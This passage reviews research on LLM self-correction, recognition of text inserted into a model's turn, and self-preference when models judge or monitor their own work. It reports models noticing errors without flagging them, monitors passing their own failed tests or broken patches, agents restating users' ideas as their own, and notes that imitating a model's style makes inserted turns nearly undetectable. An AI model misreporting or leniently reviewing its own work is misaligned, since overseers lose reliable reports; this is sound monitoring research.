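These results help explain a long-running disagreement about self-correction, in which a model criticizes its own answer and then revises it. Early studies reported large improvements. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed those studies and found no convincing case of successful self-correction in general tasks where the feedback came only from prompting the model.

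Many of the positive results depended on help that a real user wouldn't have. In some studies, the software used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Others started with answers to poor prompts, which were easy to improve. Models could usually revise an answer once they had reliable feedback, such as an error message from running the code, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves. Self-correction also worked after training on large sets of corrections, and on tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check one name at a time.

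*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Yin Li, 2026) splits self-correction into noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step and fixing it. Li tested three older models on 500 school math problems, and the table shows the results for the ones they got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Fixed | Fixed with the model's own hint about the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
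| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude fixed more errors than it identified, presumably by solving some problems again without finding the original mistake. According to the paper's abstract, hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek fixed eight errors with hints and five without. Thirty errors are too few to conclude much from that difference or from DeepSeek's low rate of fixing errors.

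The figures for noticing errors need more caution than the paper gives them. Yin Li asked only about wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100 percent. GPT-3.5 may be better than Claude at spotting errors, or it may just be more likely to call any answer wrong. The prompt for noticing errors also refers to "this solution", while the one for fixing them refers to "your previous solution", so the gap between noticing and fixing could partly come from telling the model that the solution was its own.

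Testing only wrong answers also fails to measure how often a model changes right answers to wrong ones. The more accurate a model already is, the fewer of these mistakes it takes to cancel the benefit of revision. DeepSeek fixed 5 errors and had 470 right answers, so its accuracy would fall if it spoiled 6 of them, about 1.3 percent. GPT-3.5 fixed 45 errors and had 332 right answers, so its accuracy would fall only if it spoiled more than 45 of them, or 13.6 percent.

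### Correcting an error without reporting it

A model may also notice an error, work around it and never mention it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step such as "5 × 16 = 96" into a model's reasoning and kept the cases where the model continued without flagging it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In some conditions, the prompt also repeated the false step as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory.

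Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the wrong step in 30 math problems when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but flagged it in 86.7 percent of them when the step also appeared as a memory. Qwen2.5 72B's rate rose from 16.7 to 70.0 percent. Repetition can't explain Qwen's increase, because repeating the step within its own reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3 percent. Telling Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3 percent.

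The models still often solved the problem. With the error only in their own reasoning, Llama reached the right final answer in 70.0 percent of cases and Qwen in 76.7 percent. Presenting the step as a memory made no significant difference to either figure, but it did change whether the models pointed out the error.

These results come from small samples of cases chosen because the model had failed to flag the error, so they don't measure how common the problem is. Developers also can't assume that a model will always recover silently. In another test by Chen and colleagues, on problems Qwen had previously solved, Qwen adopted a false step 83 percent of the time when it came from its own reasoning, but at most 3.3 percent of the time when the same step came from an outside source. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, named the error every time without any change of role, though the researchers ran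 only 10 to 13 trials per condition.

Silent recovery may be enough for someone who only wants the answer to a math problem, but a monitor has to report the error. If an agent has already merged a broken patch, a reviewer that works out what the code should have done but doesn't flag the patch has not prevented any harm.

### Failure to look and inability to see

A developer can investigate a missed error by showing it to the same model in a new conversation and asking directly whether anything is wrong. If the model now finds the error reliably, it had the ability before but either didn't look or didn't report what it found. If it still approves the work, it probably can't see the error. Mixing in correct work shows whether the model objects to everything.

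By this standard, models miss inserted errors mostly because they don't check for them, while small models miss their own errors mostly because they can't detect them. The coding experiment by Khullar and colleagues fits neither description well. The monitor's near-perfect baseline showed that it could detect the faults, and the researchers asked it for a rating in every format. Either it examined the patch less thoroughly when the patch was in its own turn, or it found the same faults and judged them less severely, and the ratings alone don't show which.

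*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing in a new session, partly because this should remove the trigger for the blind spot, although the study doesn't measure the blind spot directly. Even if a new session does remove the trigger, the model still needs outside information, such as the result of running the code, to find errors it can't recognize.

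## Tests of whether models recognise their own text

Khullar and colleagues found that presenting code patches in models' own turns made them more lenient mainly toward patches they had actually written. The models must therefore be responding to something in the patch itself, or to how well it fits what came before it.

*AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' cognitive abilities, describes self-recognition as attributing authorship without memory. Unlike a person who remembers writing a letter, a model can only judge whether the text looks like something it would write. It can therefore mistake a good imitation for its own work, or fail to recognise its own work when that work is unusual.

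### Text inserted into the model's own turn

Models may disown a harmful statement just because it is harmful. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games. From 1,527 questions they kept, for each model, those it answered the same way in all seven rewordings, which left between 346 and 673. They then inserted text that argued for one of the options, in one of three forms:

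- an unfinished train of thought, which the model continued before answering
- roughly the first 25 words of an answer, cut off in mid-sentence
- a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer

A follow-up message explained that someone might have tampered with the conversation, and the model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself in a separate conversation, where it was instructed to defend a position. It therefore had to detect text it had written under those instructions, rather than another model's style.

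When the text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned about a third of the inserted thoughts and openings, but only 9 percent of the complete replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 89 percent of the thoughts and 66 percent of the openings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never disowned anything.

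A model could score well on inserted text by disowning everything, so the researchers also used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of its own text the model claims + share of inserted text it disowns)

Opus 4.5 never denied writing its own untouched text, so its balanced accuracy ranged from about 55 percent for complete replies to 68 percent for thoughts. Guessing would give 50 percent. Complete replies were the hardest form for Opus 4.5 to spot, and they are also the closest to a patch that an experimenter places in an earlier turn.

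The wording of the question made a large difference. Opus 4.5 did worse in every condition when the question only asked whether it had written every word and didn't mention tampering. When it could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on inserted thoughts rose from 72 to 96 percent. On complete replies, either reasoning or a description of the signs of an insert raised it from near chance to about 70 percent. Warning the model at the start of the conversation also helped, but it increased how often Opus 4.5 abandoned its genuine earlier answer from 1 to 12 percent of cases.

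### What gives an insert away

Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied the odds that a Claude model would disown the text by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. When the text argued against the model's preference, the odds less than doubled. For Gemini 3 Flash, the change in style had no effect, but arguing against its preference multiplied the odds by 3.7.

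Imitating the model's style made the inserts much harder to detect. When the writer of the inserted text had five of the model's own replies to imitate, Opus 4.5 disowned 6 percent of the thoughts and none of the openings or complete replies. Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 89 to 4 percent on thoughts and from 66 to 3 percent on openings. When the researchers rewrote the text as pirate talk, Opus 4.5 disowned 93 percent of it, but DeepSeek V3 disowned none of it in more than 2,000 trials.

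Six models also judged complete coding sessions on SWE-bench bugs, some their own and some from other models. The table gives balanced accuracy, rounded to the nearest percent, for four versions of the question.

| Model | Plain question | No mention of insertion | Reasoning first | Signs of an insert described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 | 54 | 52 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 53 | 78 | 86 |
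| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 77 | 81 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 42 | 55 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 55 | 49 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52 | 51 | 49 | 48 |

Reasoning before answering helped Opus 4.6 a great deal but brought Opus 4.5 down almost to chance. GPT-5.2 did poorly on code but reached 74 percent on ordinary chats, where Opus 4.5 was near chance. A general ability to recognize one's own work should carry over better than this. Some of the success also came from accidental formatting clues. The testing software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. The presence of the tags changed its answers on chat logs by 24 percentage points.

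Opus 4.5 disowned 88 percent of sessions in which the inserted turns showed serious misconduct, such as stealing a model's weights. The researchers had no sessions of real misconduct by Opus 4.5 for comparison, so it may disown bad behavior whether or not the behavior was its own. But on questions about ethics and power-seeking, with inserted thoughts, it returned to its usual answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent on the trivial choices, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67 to 53 percent. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or said that it had overthought its previous answer. A model may therefore accept an out-of-character inserted action as its own mistake, which makes the inserted clicks in the computer-use experiment a more reasonable stand-in for real ones.

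In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations and asked 14 models how likely it was that the turn came from a different source. The AUROC ranged from 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Mini to 0.80 for Opus 4.6. The surrounding turns came from public datasets, so the test measures whether a model notices an odd turn, not whether it recognises its own writing. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in less than 1 percent of cases.

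### More certainty on the model's own text

Questions about authorship depend on what a model is willing to say. Asvin G. and Lindsey instead measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gives each one. Five chat models each answered the same 20 prompts, and each model processed the answers from all five. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Because the result held for every model, it can't be explained by one of them writing unusually predictable text.

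The effect seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not gone through this stage, treated the chat version's answers much like anyone else's. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the base model hadn't written those answers. A better test used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, and measured each version on its own text:

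- The base version showed no difference between its own text and other models' text.
- After training on example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn.
- After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the difference also appeared in user messages and plain text.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it further.

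Size mattered too. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

Part of the explanation is surprise. A token's surprise, *S*, is high when the model had given it a low probability. The researchers added single tokens of varying surprise to a text and found that the change in entropy roughly followed

Δ*H* / *H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*) / *H* + β.

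The first term means that a token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what comes next, and a less surprising one makes it more certain. The sensitivity *a* was similar for the base and chat models. But β was strongly negative in chat format and near zero elsewhere, so at the start of an assistant turn the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Shifting the model's internal activations toward the pattern for high surprise raised its entropy, which shows that this pattern helps cause the effect.

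A model's own patch contains fewer surprises than another model's because it consists largely of choices the model would have made anyway. This difference could be what separates real output from inserted text in the self-review experiments. It can't be sufficient, though, because Llama's entropy was also lower on its own text in a user message, the format in which models rated their own patches about the same as others'. The link between entropy and quality ratings remains untested, since Asvin G. and Lindsey collected no ratings and Khullar and colleagues did not measure entropy.

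### How a model arrives at "not me"

Asvin G. and Lindsey also examined how Llama 3.1 70B answers when asked whether its response was prefilled. Given a vague request such as "Think of a food", the chat model usually settled on a topic before writing its first word. When the researchers started its answer with a different topic, "Haggis is", the model reported that someone had prefilled it. They then replaced the model's stored internal data for the user's request with data from a request about haggis. Across five topics, the probability of the answer "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

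The reverse swap made the model report a prefill where there was none. Both swaps worked even after the answer was complete, so the model makes this comparison only when it gives a verdict. The effect on the verdict came entirely from the part of the change that did not lie along the patterns for surprise and entropy.

The model seems to compare the answer with what the request would have led it to say. It can do this without remembering writing the answer, because it can work out its plan again from the user's words. An answer written by someone else on the expected topic would probably pass as the model's own, and so might another agent's patch if it fixed the bug the way the model would have. The experiment used one older model and very simple prompts, so it is uncertain how the check works in a long coding session.

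Ackerman and Panickssery's earlier study, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), directly changed the model's claims of authorship by altering its internal activations. The study took the average difference between the model's activations on texts it had correctly claimed and on human texts it had correctly disowned, and used this difference as a direction. Adding enough of this direction made the model claim essentially every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing them. Removing the direction cut its claims of authorship from about 50 percent to under 30 percent. Changing only the activations for the text being judged, and not those for the answer, also altered the verdict.

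The direction may represent something broader than "I wrote this", and may partly stand for sounding like a chat assistant. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technically complex. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't ask the model to rate the texts, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model made to claim a text would also judge it more leniently.

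### Naming the author of an isolated text

Models did much worse when they had to recognize their writing outside a conversation. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) collected texts from ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model to pick the author of each text from a list of all ten. The models were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. On texts of about 500 words, 97.7 percent of their guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 percent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author, depending on the length of the texts.

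Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a text, yes or no. Average accuracy was 82 percent on short texts and 72 percent on long ones, below the 90 percent a model would get by always saying no. This comparison is harsher than necessary, because a model with some ability to recognise its own text would also score below 90 percent if it said yes too often.

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) avoided the problem for code by using balanced accuracy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored between 49 and 58 percent on three sets of programming problems. When the models had to choose their own solution from a pair, most apparently chose whichever was longer and better documented. GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok 4 Fast's 82 percent of the time, but always picking the longer one would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Claude Haiku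 4.5 scored 84 percent against DeepSeek-V3, whose solutions were usually shorter, and 31.5 percent against GPT-5, whose solutions were usually longer.

The researchers then removed comments and type annotations and standardized the formatting and local names. Ten of twelve retested results fell to around chance. A separately trained classifier could still tell most pairs of authors apart, so the code still contained signs of its author that the models weren't using. Quality, like length, can mislead. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), much of the apparent recognition disappeared when the competing authors were about equally capable, although such authors were also more likely to come from the same developer.

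Newer models do better on prose than the 2025 results. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers, they were right at most 35 percent of the time, and they usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's.

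Naming a developer is easier than naming a model, since Opus 5.5's answer counts as correct if it attributes an older Claude model's story to Anthropic. The prompt also asked for detailed observations before the verdict. Even so, current models can clearly recognize their own family's prose outside a conversation. This doesn't show that they can recognize their family's code. The models that Barkhordar and Thapa tested are also at least a generation older than these.

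### Why a model can spot an insert but not name itself

To name the author of an isolated text, a model has to connect a style with a name, and it may not have learned that connection. In Barkhordar and Thapa's experiment, every judge did worse than chance on two pairs of authors when asked which solution a named model had written. The judges could tell the styles apart but attached the wrong names to them. In Bai and colleagues' study, GPT-5 reasoned that it couldn't be the author because GPT-5 had not been released. A model's training data contains little about the model itself. Newer models were probably trained on far more text by earlier GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which may be why they recognise those families so well.

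A model can notice a passage it didn't write in its own turn without naming the author, by comparing the passage with the user's request, the surrounding turns, and what it would have said. This comparison detects only mismatches, so it misses a good imitation, and a stray formatting tag can cause a false alarm.

Models also fail to use information they have. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, the model's own text was much less surprising to it than human text, yet how surprising a text was had almost no relation to whether the model claimed it as its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey offer an explanation. In their experiment, the model's answer about a prefill didn't depend on its internal patterns for surprise.

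Models may also know more about AI assistants in general than about themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pushback. Even when the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only weakly with their behavior (0.24). Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28). If models' knowledge of their writing is similarly general, they should find it easier to tell their text from a person's than from another assistant's. Ackerman and Panickssery found this in Llama 3 8B. After they trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its writing from human writing, but mostly not from other chat models' writing.

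### Taking the user's idea for its own

A model can also make the opposite mistake and present someone else's idea as its own. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents real bug reports along with a confident but wrong suggestion from the user about the cause or the fix. The suggestions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's fix rate from 77 to 69 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 78 to 71 percent.

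The agents often described the user's suggestion as their own thought. In one case the user proposed changing a function called "stack", and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself." To measure how common this was, the researchers had a language model extract every claim that an agent explicitly attributed to itself or to the user, and decide which claims matched the suggestion. An agent might come up with the same wrong idea unaided, so they ran the same analysis on sessions without the suggestion. Both Gemini models they compared stated the idea in the first person more than twice as often when the user had suggested it.

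Wu and colleagues call this source confusion, but the wording alone doesn't prove that the agents had lost track of where the idea came from. People also say "I think" about a suggestion that has persuaded them. The users' suggestions began with "I think", so the agents may have partly copied the phrasing. Asking the agents whose idea it was would have been a more direct test.

A user's suggestion could affect a later review even if the agent knows where it came from. Once the agent has restated the idea and written a patch around it, the patch is text the model actually generated in its own turn, and models were most lenient toward broken code under those conditions. A developer who suggests a wrong fix and then asks the agent whether the result is ready to merge may therefore get a lenient review of their own mistake.

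## Comparisons of how models grade their own unlabelled work

A developer can ask GPT-4 which of two summaries is better without revealing that GPT-4 wrote one of them. GPT-4 shows self-preference if it picks its own summary more often than the quality justifies, possibly because it recognises its own writing. Early experiments seemed to support that explanation. Later ones found that much of the apparent favouritism came from the model's answers being better or from ordinary mistakes in judging, although these didn't account for all of it.

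### Recognition and preference rise together

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another asked which the model had written. The score for each question was the probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25 percent of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58 percent and Llama 2's in 89 percent.

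All three models recognised their own summaries more often than chance and tended to prefer them. The researchers could detect this preference without knowing which summaries were better, by comparing the models' scores. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about quality, and GPT-4 scored its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 would score its own 0.3. For every pair of models, the two scores added up to more than 1, so each model rated its own summaries higher than the other model did.

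The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90 percent. The models' preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

One worry was that training had made the models write better summaries, which they would then rightly prefer. To check, the researchers had judges compare summaries from before and after training. The judges slightly preferred the old ones, giving the new ones an average of 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference. (This leaves out training runs that damaged the models so badly that some summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2".)

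The researchers also trained models on tasks unrelated to authorship: comparing length, counting vowels, judging readability, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models fit the same linear relationship, which suggests that training for recognition had not created it by itself.

But the shared line could have other causes. A model that usually picks whichever summary comes first scores about 0.5 on both questions. If training of any kind weakens that tendency, both scores can move away from 0.5 together without one causing the other. Training for recognition also rewards a model for choosing its own summary from a pair, and the model may keep doing so when given a similar prompt about quality.

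Results for single pairs of summaries are mixed. On one of the news collections, the rank correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 in GPT-3.5 after full training, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 in Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. They thought proving causation would require tools that did not yet exist for examining a model's internal workings.

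### A preference for predictable text

A judge might favour its own writing just because that writing is easy for it to predict. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token in turn. Low perplexity means that the text rarely surprised the model.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favour text they find predictable. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They grouped the pairs by the difference in the answers' perplexity, which is lower when the judge finds a text more predictable, and compared the judges' choices with the human votes. Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity answers, and several did so more strongly than people.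 For most judges the pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was their own. If predictability explains the preference, a judge would favour another model's text just as much when it found that text equally predictable.

The account also fits Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that Llama 3 8B's claims of authorship were almost unrelated to how surprising a text was. A model could prefer familiar text without identifying it as its own.

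"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" found the strongest self-preference in GPT-4 but could not measure that model's perplexity, which is the main gap in its evidence. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5 percent of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5 percent when they preferred the other answer. The paper uses the difference, 0.52, as its measure of bias.

That figure probably exaggerates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so the few votes against it may include many close calls and unusual preferences. An impartial judge would also agree with those votes less often than with votes for GPT-4, but the measure doesn't include such a judge for comparison, so it can't show how much less often.

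### Deserved and undeserved preference

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge their own answers against those of seven other models on math, factual knowledge and short programs. The prompts did not say which model wrote each answer. The answers could be checked without human votes, so when exactly one answer in a pair was right, the researchers could tell whether a judge's vote for itself was justified.

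Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answers on math were justified 97 percent of the time, but when its own answer was the wrong one, it voted for itself 86 percent of the time. Both figures can be true because its answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the model's answer is right in 960 and wrong in 40, and it votes for itself in all 960 and in 34 of the 40. Then 960 of its 994 votes for itself, or 97 percent, are justified, even though it does badly on the 40 pairs where a monitor needs to do well.

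Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were generally more likely to defend the ones they gave. However, a confused judge might vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, and the experiment had no comparison to test for this.

### Comparing a judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* adds that comparison. The researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and had it compare its answer with a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked again. For each question, self-preference is

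probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for the other model's wrong answer.

The table shows some of the results. On tasks with no single right answer, "worse" takes the place of "wrong".

| Judge | Task | Vote for its own wrong or worse answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Math | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
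| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Math | 40.8% | −1.6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

On math, Gemma voted for its own wrong answers 41 percent of the time, but it did the same for other models' wrong answers, so the figure is not evidence of favouritism. Qwen2.5-72B still voted for its own wrong answers more often than for other models', though this result comes from only 20 wrong answers.

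In 37,448 comparisons that repeated the experiments of four earlier studies, 51 percent of the original findings remained statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, these surviving findings cover 89.6 percent of the total self-preference. According to the body of the paper, however, 89.6 percent is the average share of the measured self-preference that also appears when the judge evaluates someone else's wrong answer, which leaves 10.4 percent.

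The reductions also vary widely around the average, which matches the mean of the percentage reductions in the 50 tests that did not involve news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100 percent because the judge was harder on its own mistakes than on other models', and these raise the average. Qwen2.5-32B kept more than half of its measured self-preference on a test of general helpfulness.

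The repeat of the news summary experiment weakens the original case for recognition. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. If they had recognised their own summaries and favoured them for that reason, they should have been more likely to vote for them. However, the result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were worse.

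The same problem affects other open-ended tasks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the majority vote of three other models as its standard of quality for these tasks. More of the self-preference remained than on math, but this may only reflect a difference in taste between the judge and those three models.

Another model's mistake could also be more obvious, which would make the judge look biased toward its own answers. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and the results were similar but less precise.

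Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced undeserved votes for a judge's own answers. With the new comparison, this benefit became inconsistent, and the Qwen models often showed more self-preference when they reasoned first.

### Failed tests that a judge passes

Coding provides the closest parallel to a monitor reviewing a patch. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models write programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The same models then judged whether each program met a series of yes-or-no criteria, each corresponding to one software test. The researchers already knew the results of the tests, so they could calculate

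ratio = share of its own failed tests that the judge passes / average share of other models' failed tests that it passes.

The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone gets a ratio of 1.

| Judge | Passes its own failed tests | Passes other models' failed tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
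| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 97 percent, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 95 percent. GPT-5 caught 98 percent of other models' failures but missed more than a third of its own. The ratio alone is a poor guide for choosing a monitor. Gemma, for example, had almost no self-preference, but it marked most failed tests as passed, whoever wrote the program.

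GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot than other models' because it is a stronger programmer. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups reported for it. In the easiest group, it marked none of its own failures as passing. They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed, and found ratios from 5.5 to 12.3.

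Even these comparisons don't rule out every cause unrelated to authorship. When GPT-5 grades its own work, it may miss the same mistakes it missed when writing it, while another model can fail the same test because of a mistake that GPT-5 can detect. The ratio of 20 may therefore reflect these missed mistakes more than GPT-5 favoring its own work.

These results are also hard to reconcile with the coding experiment by Khullar and colleagues, where models in a new conversation almost perfectly ranked their own working patches above their broken ones. Predicting the result of a particular test may be harder than rating a whole patch. Either way, a model that scores almost perfectly on one kind of code review may still miss its own mistakes on another.

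Other tasks showed weaker effects. On instructions that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, only two of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. On medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its scoring of the other models would predict. Two Llama judges graded their own medical answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

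### Testing recognition and predictability on the same judges

Pombal and colleagues also tested both proposed causes of self-preference. They asked nine open-weight judges (GPT-5 was not among them) whether they had written each output, then calculated the ratio separately for the outputs they claimed and those they did not.

| Task | Ratio for outputs the judge claimed | Ratio for outputs it did not claim |
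|---|---|---|
| Programs | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical conversations | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Checkable instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The results for programs match what the recognition account predicts. Judges were lenient toward failures in programs they recognised as their own and strict toward failures in programs they did not. The difference for checkable instructions is small enough to be due to chance.

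However, the researchers did not change whether a judge recognised a program, so the cause could run the other way. A judge that thinks a program works may be more willing to claim it, just as some models in Wang and colleagues' study claimed successful coding sessions more readily than failed ones. The figures also pool nine judges. If the lenient judges claim most programs and the strict ones claim few, the two columns will differ even if recognition has no effect on any judge.

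Predictability did not account for all of the self-preference either. If it were the only cause, judges would treat equally predictable outputs alike. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for programs, but 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for checkable instructions. A quarter is a broad group, so a judge's own programs may still have been the most predictable ones in it.

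For programs, the ratio depended strongly on length. It was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own outputs and 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because a judge has more trouble checking a long program and relies instead on whether it looks right.

### One answer, several judges

Instead of comparing different answers, researchers can keep the answer the same and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 clinical questions that American physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The main measure is

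bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer.

A positive number means that the model that wrote the answer ranked it closer to first than the other judges did. All eight judges ranked the same answer, so writing well doesn't by itself make a model look biased. The average was 1.22 places, with individual models ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria hardly changed the average.

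The measure limits how much bias a model can show when other judges already rank its answers near the top. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.97, only the fourth largest of the eight models. But the other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, and it ranked them at about 1.04, so it could hardly have favoured itself more. Its bias may therefore be stronger than its position suggests.

Counting how often a model ranks its own answer above a competitor's can be even more misleading. Claude Opus 5 did so 99.4 percent of the time, largely because the other judges also ranked its answers highest. Qwen 3.8 27B did so only 18.8 percent of the time, but it ranked its weak answers higher than the other judges did.

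A model can also score its own answers lower than other judges do but rank them higher. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge scores all answers strictly but still favours its own over its competitors'.

The seven other judges are an imperfect reference. The researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' opinions, so a model may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the other judges were wrong.

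### Subtracting strictness and quality

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a formula to adjust scores for how strict the judge was and how strong the model that did the work was. Nine models worked on 178 real requests from scientists, and three judges scored the results from 0 to 10 without being told which model had produced them. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models. The average scores were as follows.

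| Judge | Its score for its own work | Its score for others' work | Other judges' score for its work | Other judges' score for others' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 5.06 | 8.10 | 6.09 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.26 | 6.11 | 6.80 | 5.76 |

Sol graded its own work more leniently than it graded everyone else's, even though it gave itself 7.90 and the other judges gave it 8.10. On everyone else's work, Sol's scores were 1.03 points lower than the other judges' (5.06 compared with 6.09). If it had been equally strict with itself, it would have given its own work 7.07, which is 0.83 points below its actual score.

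The same calculation in one line is

self-preference = (own work − others' work, as this judge scores them) − (own work − others' work, as the other judges score them).

For Sol this is (7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = 2.84 − 2.01 = +0.83. The other judges also rated Sol's work 2.01 points above average, so the formula subtracts that part of the gap instead of treating it as favouritism. For Grok the result is only +0.11.

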